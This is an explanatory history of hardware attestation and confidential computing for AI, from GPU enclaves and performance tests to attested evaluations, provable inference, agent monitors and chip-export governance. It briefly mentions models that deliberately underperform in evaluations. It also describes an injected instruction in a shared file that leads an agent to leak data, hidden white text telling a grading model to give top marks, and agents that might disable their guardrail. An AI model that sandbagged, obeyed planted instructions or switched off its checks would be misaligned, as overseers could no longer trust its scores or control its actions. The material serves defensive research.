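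An administrator may also be able to read data in a confidential virtual machine through Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to manage groups of servers. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) explain in *ENCLAVEX* that Kubernetes has a command for opening a session inside a running program's environment, which gives the administrator access to the data there. Their system releases keys to one measured program instead of the whole virtual machine, and blocks copying of its memory. Another remedy is to forbid such sessions in the rules that the attestation evidence covers.

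In one test, attesting the processor and the GPU took about 1.16 seconds, and attesting the program added 0.015 seconds. The test excluded network delays, and it skipped Intel's signature check because the processor was a pre-production model. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow individual requests.

### The CENSUS evaluation on Google Cloud

CENSUS tested whether a customer could attest the whole chain on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. Intel's composite service did not yet work there, so CENSUS joined the two checks by hand:

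1. The client sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates a certificate and returns a TDX quote containing the nonce and the certificate's hash.
2. The client checks the quote and opens an encrypted connection to the holder of that certificate.
3. The virtual machine has the GPU attested with a second nonce, which it generates itself, and returns NVIDIA's signed result.
4. The client checks the result and uploads its program.

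The client relies on the virtual machine to ensure the second nonce is fresh, so the GPU check is reliable only if the processor check before it is. As with other designs that tie evidence to a server's key, the link also fails if the private key leaks.

The basic checks worked, but CENSUS found that customers could not fully examine what they were trusting. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source code and got the expected hash, but Intel offered no way to do the same for the TDX module, and Google did not publish the source code of the virtual machine's firmware. Intel could also derive the private keys that certify its processors' attestation keys, so in principle it could forge a quote, though CENSUS considered this unlikely.

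CENSUS also warned customers to compare the token from Intel's service with the original quote. During the tests, it found a bug in Intel's service and reported it to Intel. CENSUS could not divide an H100 between several customers, and a driver newer than the recommended one crashed the virtual machine.

### What protection costs in speed

Confidential mode adds delay when data crosses the encrypted path, but it barely slows the calculations themselves. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that NVIDIA's B300 GPU multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in this mode.

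Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured that delay in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. On a B200, each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The software they tested sent about 185 commands for each step, which adds

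185 × 12 = 2,220 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds.

In this test, eight requests shared each step, and the measured time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The 2.28-millisecond delay matters less when more requests share a step.

NVIDIA claimed in 2026 that confidential inference runs at "up to 98%" of normal speed, based on tests on a server with B300 GPUs and Intel TDX. It ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, with serving software newly modified for confidential mode. The tests used 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with inputs of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens and outputs of 1,024. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, so 98% is close to the best result, and the worst was 92.5%.

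*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports an independent test that employees of Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla, ran on Google Cloud with a single H100. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% for one model and 17.5% for another. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential speed instead of the normal speed. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. Schambach and colleagues found larger losses on an H200 with short requests.

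| Test | GPUs and model | Conditions | Cost in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5-397B | Adapted software | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Adapted software, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B | Unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, several models | Default scheduling | 13% to 27% |
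| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 10 and 5 requests a second | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 128 tokens in and out, 1 to 64 requests at once | 35% to 63%, falling as requests increase |

Much of the difference comes from software. Ordinary serving programs copy results out of the GPU while it works on the next step. In confidential mode these copies block the program, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which cut the loss on one GPU to under 1%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single setting.

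They also reduced the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by transferring the weights over several secure channels at once. The two teams work for Confidential.ai and Phala, companies with an interest in confidential computing. Their explanations agree, though, and they also published the poor results of unmodified software. The hospital should ask for a test with its own requests and the software that the company will run, since confidential computing slows short answers more than long ones.

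### From one GPU to a rack

Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because the confidential mode on their server did not support several. NVIDIA's newer B200 and B300 servers support up to eight linked GPUs in this mode and encrypt the traffic between them, and Intel's service can attest all eight together. Asad and Grunseid ran and trained models on eight B200s. Training was 10% to 13% slower in their recommended configurations, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between GPUs.

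A company can also divide a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different customers. Yin and Wang tested this with two customers at once, each with two GPUs, and each customer saw only its own GPUs. However, attestation does not cover the host software that configures the switches linking the GPUs, so a customer can check the GPUs but has to trust the operator to configure the links correctly.

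Training one model across many servers is harder. Normally a GPU can exchange data directly with the server's network card. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the main processors of both servers. Verda, a European cloud provider, offers confidential servers with eight B200s or B300s, but in late November 2026 its *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* still listed training across several servers as planned.

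Verda also assures customers that someone who probes the memory bus gets only encrypted data. This is accurate, but the TEE.fail attack on an AMD server, the type Verda uses, needed only encrypted data.

NVIDIA's next step is to protect a whole rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment on that scale. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would offer it from the second half of the year. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* has since reported that production has started. NVIDIA's claim covers a single rack, but the largest training runs use many.

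### Private AI services on phones

Few people will ever run a verifier, so Apple, Meta and Google have built the check into phones. In each case, the same company runs the servers and writes the software that checks them, so outsiders' ability to inspect the service matters more than in the hospital's case.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers use Apple's own chips, which combine the main processor and the GPU, so data do not cross a connection between the two as they would with a separate NVIDIA GPU. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers with publicly logged software can read it. Apple publishes the software images, source code for some components and a test version that researchers can run on a Mac. It allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging it, so researchers may find a problem only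 after the software has handled requests.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, uses AMD confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Outsiders can inspect the logged images but could not rebuild them from source code when Trail of Bits reviewed the system.

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) instead of GPUs. Google published a technical description and a security review it had commissioned from NCC Group. The reviewers concluded that Google had limited the risk of outsiders or unexpected processes reaching users' data, unless Google as an organisation chose to allow it. Users are therefore protected from a rogue employee, but they must still trust the company.

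OpenAI and Anthropic have also published plans. In May 2024 OpenAI called for GPUs that prove their identity and state before receiving model weights, so the weights stay encrypted until they reach the chip. That would protect OpenAI's property more than its users. In November 2025 it said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described a research design in which a small trusted program decrypts users' data just before the AI chip processes them. None of these publications came with a service that customers could attest.

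## Proving claims about AI models and agents, 2022 to 2026

Key release and GPU attestation can assure the hospital that an approved program is running the developer's model on protected hardware, but they don't show how well the model works. Developers usually publish test scores in a model card, a short document that also covers the model's training data and known limits, and buyers have to take the figures on trust. Several research groups have used evidence from protected hardware to back up such figures.

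### From a test run to a signed score

Suppose the developer claims that its model scored 82% on a test of 500 medical questions. An enclave can produce evidence for this in four steps:

1. The evaluation program loads the model's weights and the test set into protected memory and hashes both.
2. It puts every question to the model, compares the answers with the answer key and counts 410 correct ones.
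3. It writes the two hashes and the score into a short record and passes the record's hash to the hardware.
4. The hardware signs that hash together with its own measurement of the evaluation program.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, write the signed record as

Sign("accuracy", h(M), h(D), A),

where h is a hash function, M the model, D the test set and A the score. Each part prevents a different kind of cheating:

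| Missing from the evidence | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Run the test on a better model |
| Hash of the test set | Delete the 90 questions the model got wrong and claim 100% |
| Measurement of the evaluation program | Use a program that signs any number |
| The score itself | Publish a different number next to a genuine signature |

If the signature is valid and the hashes match the expected values, the hospital may conclude that a model with these weights answered 82% of these questions correctly, by this program's count.

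That conclusion is of little use if the test is poor. The questions may be too easy or unrelated to the hospital's patients, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the model may have seen the questions during training. The signature is valid in all these cases. Duddu and colleagues accept that attestation shows which computation took place, not whether it was correct. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to vouch for the test set, for example by signing its hash. Even if the 500 questions were a fair random sample of the hospital's own, chance would leave a margin of error of more than three percentage points either way.

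The developer may also test one model and sell another. To rule this out, the hospital needs evidence about the model that answers its own requests. For each answer, an enclave can sign a record containing h(M) and the hashes of the question and the answer. The hospital then checks that the h(M) in this record matches the one in the record with the score.

### Laminator and its successor

Laminator produces signed records for several stages of a model's life. Duddu and colleagues use the term "property cards" for model cards, data sheets on training data and their own "inference cards" on individual answers. One SGX enclave measures the make-up of the training data, such as the ratio of men to women, and others train the model, test it and answer queries. An enclave whose code printed 82% regardless of the real result would also get a valid signature, so an endorser has to certify which enclave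 may support which kind of claim.

Duddu and colleagues tested six small models, the largest with about 15 million parameters. Hashing and attestation added at most 2.05% to the time for describing a data set, 0.32% to training and 0.35% to measuring accuracy. Single answers were a different matter. The smallest model answered in 0.75 milliseconds, while attestation took 29, an overhead of 3,955%. The remedy is to attest a signing key once and let the enclave sign each answer with it. This cut the overhead to between 17% and 117%. (The paper prints these figures as 0.17% and 1.17% because it gives the ratio without multiplying by 100.)

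All these percentages are relative to the same work in an enclave without Laminator, and that work was already slow. Training a text classifier with under 2 million parameters took 59 hours.

Large language models need GPUs, and their training data often do not fit into protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves claims about them using a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The training program reads records from an untrusted disk in random order, and the operator could swap a record after it was checked, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it. It then combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on their order. Addition has this property, since hashes of 12, 7 and 40 add up to 59 in any order. PAL\*M uses an incremental multiset hash, which also makes it infeasible to find a different collection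 of records with the same combined hash.

This adds more overhead than a single hash of the whole file. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan reports overheads of 68% for describing a data set, 5.66% for training and 0.17% to 10.11% for evaluating a model, all with the data on disk. The 68% matters less because a developer has to describe each data set only once. With the data in memory, the overhead for evaluation was 0.12% to 2.60%.

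Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model. This is a serious limitation because the developer making the claim may own the server. With an attestation key like those extracted in the TEE.fail experiments, the developer could sign any score without running the test. A score is more credible if the test ran in a data centre that the developer does not control.

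### Attestable Audits

Publishing a good test can spoil it, because developers can then train their models on the questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for an auditor who wants to keep the test secret and a developer who wants to keep the weights secret:

1. **Prepare.** If the model is too big for the protected machine that will run the audit, another one compresses it. This machine signs the hashes of the full and the compressed version together.
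2. **Audit.** The auditor and the developer check the evidence from a new protected machine and send it the encrypted test and the encrypted weights. The machine runs the test in a sandbox and publishes the signed score in a transparency log, with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
3. **Use.** Another protected machine fetches the signed score from the log and loads the model only if its hash matches. With each answer, it returns evidence that links the model, the score, the question and the answer.

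The third step connects the model that passed the audit to the one that customers use.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype without a GPU on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of protected virtual machines. They compressed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to four bits per weight and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the compressed model scored 51.4%, and the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. Part of this gap arose because the models could take in different amounts of text. If a provider audits the compressed model and serves the full one, customers learn that the audited model derives from the served one, but its score may differ from the served model's by several points.

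The compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in how the model chooses words. A developer who could repeat an audit and publish only the best run would gain a few points. A log of every run, including abandoned ones, would expose this.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as the same processors without an enclave and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The abstract's figure of 21.7 times compares the unprotected processors with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of around five times on protected GPUs, but later H100 tests on Google Cloud suggest that the overhead would be much smaller.

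Anyone who relies on the prototype has to trust Amazon, which supplies and operates the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each audit on different manufacturers' hardware, so people can choose which evidence to believe. But a flaw in any one of the machines could then leak the weights and the test.

### Two organisations and one evaluation

An audit of this kind needs two organisations to agree on what the protected machine will run. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial of that process by OpenMined, with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. OpenMined develops software that lets people analyse data they cannot see. The trial used an H100 in confidential mode with an AMD confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five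 rows of a biology data set for the institute's secret questions.

Each side first provided a mock version of what it wanted to protect. A researcher used these to write the evaluation code, which both sides reviewed and signed. The enclave then received the real model and questions, ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Transferring the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing the evaluation, checking it and agreeing to it. Reviewers of a real evaluation would have to read far more code and notice if the code copied the secret questions into the results. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally hide. The trial is better evidence about procedure than about security,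 since nobody tried to attack it and the secrets were stand-ins.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

In Direct Anonymous Attestation, a chip uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows a secret number without revealing the number. Larger zero-knowledge proofs can cover a model's whole calculation. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof with mathematics alone, so a hospital using the model would not have to trust a chip manufacturer, and a stolen attestation key would not help anyone forge a proof.

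The obstacle to proving claims about AI models has been the time needed to compute the proofs. According to *DiFR* (2025), a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another system needed 2,646 seconds for each token from a smaller model.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving,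 and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

Proving answers is already practical for an audit. If each of the 500 medical questions takes 200 tokens, FlashProve could prove the whole test in about 15 minutes on one GPU. A company that proved every answer it served would need dozens of GPUs for each one it uses now, but it could prove a random selection of them instead.

FlashProve covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and chooses words deterministically. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists this among FlashProve's limits, along with a maximum of 1,024 tokens and the possibility that proof times reveal something about the weights. Commercial models normally calculate with rounded decimals and choose words partly at random, so their answers can differ from the provable ones. An auditor would again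 be testing a close variant of the model that customers use.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, wants to prove things about the model as the company serves it. The method checks randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation and allows for rounding. If a provider cheats in a fraction σ of the work, k random checks all miss the cheating with probability

(1 − σ)^k.

Song assumes that a dishonest provider may try 2⁶⁴ times, and wants at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance that any attempt succeeds. With σ at one half, that takes at least 104 checks. Song uses three groups of 105, or 315 in all. But a provider who skips just under half of the work can still pass. Limiting skipped work to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

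*Sable* (2026) drops the requirement to hide the weights. It reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because it used a faster GPU. Proofs about training have also improved. Duddu and colleagues cited 72 seconds to prove one training pass over the data for a simple statistical model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens.

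| System | Whom or what users must trust | Largest model tested | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel SGX | 15 million parameters | Up to 0.35% for an accuracy score, compared with the same run in an enclave |
| PAL\*M | Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 | 8 billion parameters | 0.12% to 10.11% for an evaluation |
| Attestable Audits | Amazon | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 2.2 times the cost of the same processors, 48 times that of a GPU |
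| FlashProve | The proof system and its code | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |

Whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof of a model's answer has to run the model, and so sees both the question and the answer. The hospital could use a proof to check which model the company ran, but it would still need protected hardware to keep the company from reading the records.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

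A test score applies to a model as it was on the day of the test. Many companies now offer AI agents, in which a language model searches the web, runs other software and sends messages for its user. Their developers often promise a guardrail, a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers, but users cannot see whether it is on.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put the guardrail into a small open-source program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent:

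1. A protected virtual machine starts this program, and the hardware measures it.
2. The developer loads the secret agent into the program, so the measurement does not cover the agent.
3. A user sends a request x. The guardrail checks it and the agent's reply r.
4. The hardware signs the measurement together with Hash(x, r).
5. The user compares the measurement with that of the published program, and the hash with the request and the reply.

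Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The users' checks caught every change the researchers made to the guardrail, the evidence or the reply. Guardrails and replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and creating the evidence added a tenth of a second. The machine this required cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as one that could run the agent without protection.

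Jin and colleagues warn users not to read this evidence as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test. The guardrail also has to be public so that users can recognise its measurement, which lets a dishonest developer keep testing wording until some gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents valid evidence and still misleads its users. An agent that can run commands inside the protected machine might also switch the guardrail off, so they suggest loading text instructions but no executable code.

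The prototype also relied on outside companies' servers to run both Llama Guard and the language model behind the agent. The evidence shows that the open-source program sent the text to those services and acted on the reply, but users have to trust that the services ran the models they advertise. Running Llama Guard on a protected GPU would remove that dependence.

### Comparing an agent's actions with its job

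An agent on a supercomputer runs with all of its user's permissions. An attacker can hide instructions in a shared data file, and an agent that follows them may send secret data out inside its normal encrypted messages to a language model. Identity checks do not help, because the agent is the one the user started. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing what the agent does with what its job requires. Its system is called AEGIS but is unrelated to the boot process and the processor of the same name earlier in this history.

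Before the job starts, AEGIS receives a profile of the files the agent may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, take it from a template or have a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the supercomputer's job scheduler. A probe in the Linux kernel then records the agent's actions. Once a second, the machine sends a signed record to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and with the actions of other agents. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts its access to shared files, suspends it or ends it.

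In tests on one machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials. Detection took half a second because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second interval. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had left the machine, enough for a password or a patient's diagnosis. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time, although the probe slowed file reading by 28% in a stress test. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these had only 42 actions in total. In a separate simulation, it caught three of the four attacks without its optional list of known attack phrases and all four with it.

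Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action counts as a violation only if the profile rules it out. An agent that leaks data slowly, within its allowance and to an approved address, would pass. They also assume that the kernel, probe and scheduler can be trusted. AEGIS can therefore help a computing centre protect itself against hijacked agents, but it does not protect outsiders from the centre, because whoever controls the kernel can make it sign a clean record. To convince the hospital, the company would have to run the agent and the probe in a confidential virtual machine, with a measurement that covers the kernel, probe and profile.

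### Code, conduct and the old objection

Semantic and property-based attestation were early answers to the objection that a hash does not describe what a program will do. The objection is stronger for AI models, because an expert can read a short program and predict what it will do, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights.

Attested tests provide a sample of past behaviour in place of the missing prediction. They answer the objection for the inputs tested, but are evidence of varying quality for other inputs. The model may also weaken that evidence. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, and a signed score from such a model would be genuine but misleading.

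Records of individual decisions also give people something specific to contest. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record for every grant application that an AI model scores. It contains hashes of the file the applicant sent and of the text the model read, the measurement of the model and the scoring rules, the time and the result. The file and the text can differ because the agency first removes hidden content, such as white text that tells the model to award top marks. An appeals board could use the record to show that the agency had applied the wrong rules or altered the application. Bicakci stresses that the record could not show whether the score was fair.

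Guardrails and action monitors come closest to describing how an agent behaves, because they check its behaviour as it happens, much like Anderson's reference monitor. They are also subject to Schneider's limit, so they can enforce only rules that a program can check from the actions so far. The hospital could restrict a summarising agent to reading one patient's record and returning one page of text, and attestation could show that this restriction was in force. A doctor who has read the record would still need to judge whether the page is medically accurate.

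## Attestation in AI regulation and treaty proposals, 2023 to 2026

A hospital can refuse to buy a model if the developer offers no evidence about it. Governments want to know how companies and other countries use AI chips, but some of them are less willing to share that information than a developer trying to make a sale.

Current rules are based mainly on the number of calculations, or floating-point operations, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Training on this scale needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few factories can make, so governments may be able to detect it. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance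 of AI Compute* that these rules rely on figures developers report themselves, and that no government has set up an independent technical way to check them.

### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check a developer's account of its training runs. The proposal extends an earlier idea called proof of learning. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, partly at random, so a series of intermediate weights is evidence of how the developer arrived at the final ones. In outline, the scheme works as follows:

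1. During training, firmware on each chip saves a snapshot of the weights at intervals and hashes it.
2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The inspectors later choose a sample of chips and read their logs.
4. The developer accounts for the hashes with a record of the training run, including the snapshots and the data it used between them.
5. The inspectors pick a stretch of the run, start from one snapshot, repeat the training on the recorded data and compare the result with the next snapshot.
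6. They check the run against the rule, such as a limit on the number of operations.

If the developer can't account for a hash, it may have hidden a run.

Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. If the inspectors pick k chips at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is about

(1 − 0.01)^k,

which is 5% for 300 chips. The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of the developer's chips. They would never sample chips that the developer bought in secret, so the scheme also needs a register that follows each chip from the factory. Ansari considers such a register feasible soon, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023.

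Repeating part of the training requires the weights and the data, which the developer wants to keep secret. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too slow and suggested that both sides agree on a neutral group of computers to do the check. Such proofs have become much faster since then, but the published ones for training still cover only short passages of text. Nobody has proved that the record-keeping is secure, so a developer might be able to forge a record that passes the check. Shavit left that problem to later work, and Ansari still listed it as open in April 2026.

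The logs are also only as reliable as the firmware that writes them, though NVIDIA's GPUs can already attest their firmware. In Pretschner, Hilty and Basin's terms for usage control, Shavit's scheme makes a limit on training observable but does not stop a developer from breaking it.

### A secure processor next to the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design by James Petrie and colleagues, could also prevent violations. The manufacturer would put a second, smaller "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, in the same tamper-resistant enclosure. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

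The guarantee processor monitors every access, much like Anderson's 1972 reference monitor. If sensors in the enclosure detect a break-in, the processor wipes its secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues recommend building the processor from open-source designs so that people who distrust the manufacturer can review the logic.

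The processor would count the operations the chip performs, hash the training data and sign records of both. A developer could then prove that a training run stayed below a computation limit. The developer could also prove that a particular computation did not happen, by accounting for all the work the chip did. For enforcement, the chip could require a licence that expires unless renewed, and the licence could depend on the consent of a majority of the governments on a list.

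Nobody has built and tested such a chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip down.

Petrie has also described an alternative without an enclosure, in which thousands of small security blocks are scattered across the chip and each disables part of the essential logic when its licence expires. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for defences against side channels. The cheapest option would use the H100's existing counters for operations and memory traffic.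 NVIDIA added them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they are better suited to regulating cooperative companies than to dealing with a hostile state.

### What is ready and what needs research

Ansari used a four-point scale to rate 20 mechanisms for governing AI chips and training. Ansari's companion paper, *Beyond Training* (September 2026), rated 20 more for inference, when people use a trained model. The table gives examples from both papers.

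| Rating | Chips and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls | Token counts, customer accounts, output filters, rate limits |
| Near-term | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers | Attested inference, logs of which parts of a model were active |
| Needs research | Operation counters that resist tampering, attested training, Shavit's scheme, FlexHEG, off-switches in chips | Zero-knowledge proofs, a signed certificate for each answer |
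| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments sign | Energy use per request |

The mechanisms in the top row mostly use records and powers that already exist, and they work best when the operator cooperates. For example, software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who disguises the work. A treaty between rivals would depend most on mechanisms that still need research.

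Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. On that estimate, work begun in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects a few countries to control advanced chipmaking until sometime between 2032 and 2036, and without that control nobody could make every manufacturer include the mechanisms.

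The second paper starts from a gap in the training rules, which is that developers can get more out of a model after training by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computation during use. Fifteen of the 20 inference mechanisms rely on technology that large providers already sell. The "usable now" rating means only that such a product exists. The paper rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. One author assigned the ratings in both papers, though a second rater checked seven of the inference ratings and agreed exactly on five.

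Newer hardware and software have overtaken three of the details:

- **Attested training.** The April paper says that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet work with several at once. NVIDIA's newer servers support eight, and its Vera Rubin system is meant to cover a whole rack. The largest training runs use many racks, so attesting a whole run is still a research problem.
- **Attested inference.** The rating of "near-term" reflects what four large providers offered to programmers in May 2026. WhatsApp and Google already run attested AI services for phone users.
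- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** The September paper knew of demonstrations on small models only. FlashProve has since proved answers from a much larger one, though at a cost that suits audits better than everyday use.

### Finding a chip by the speed of its reply

Some rules depend on where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025.

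A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a nonce and timing the signed reply, a method D-GATE used for data spaces. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds, or at most 5 each way, puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a careful inspector might use D-GATE's figure of 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

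An operator can delay a chip's reply, so a regulator has to require a fast one. A fast reply can confirm that the chip is near an approved place. If a chip stops answering, this method can't locate it, and someone has to search for it in person.

Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, so the server would have to be nearby.

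The check, like D-GATE, fails if somebody extracts the signing key, as in TEE.fail. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, because a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

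### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version that month. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), written by a member of the public without legal training, compares the two. The House version would give the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days, and a choice of several mechanisms, including location checks by network delay and "periodic on-site audits". The department would also have two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, then two more years in which it could, but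 need not, require them. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move smuggled chips beforehand, and wants random inspections.

In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, contradicted the claim that tracking was infeasible. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect shipments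 at customers' sites. NVIDIA has not announced a start date or penalties.

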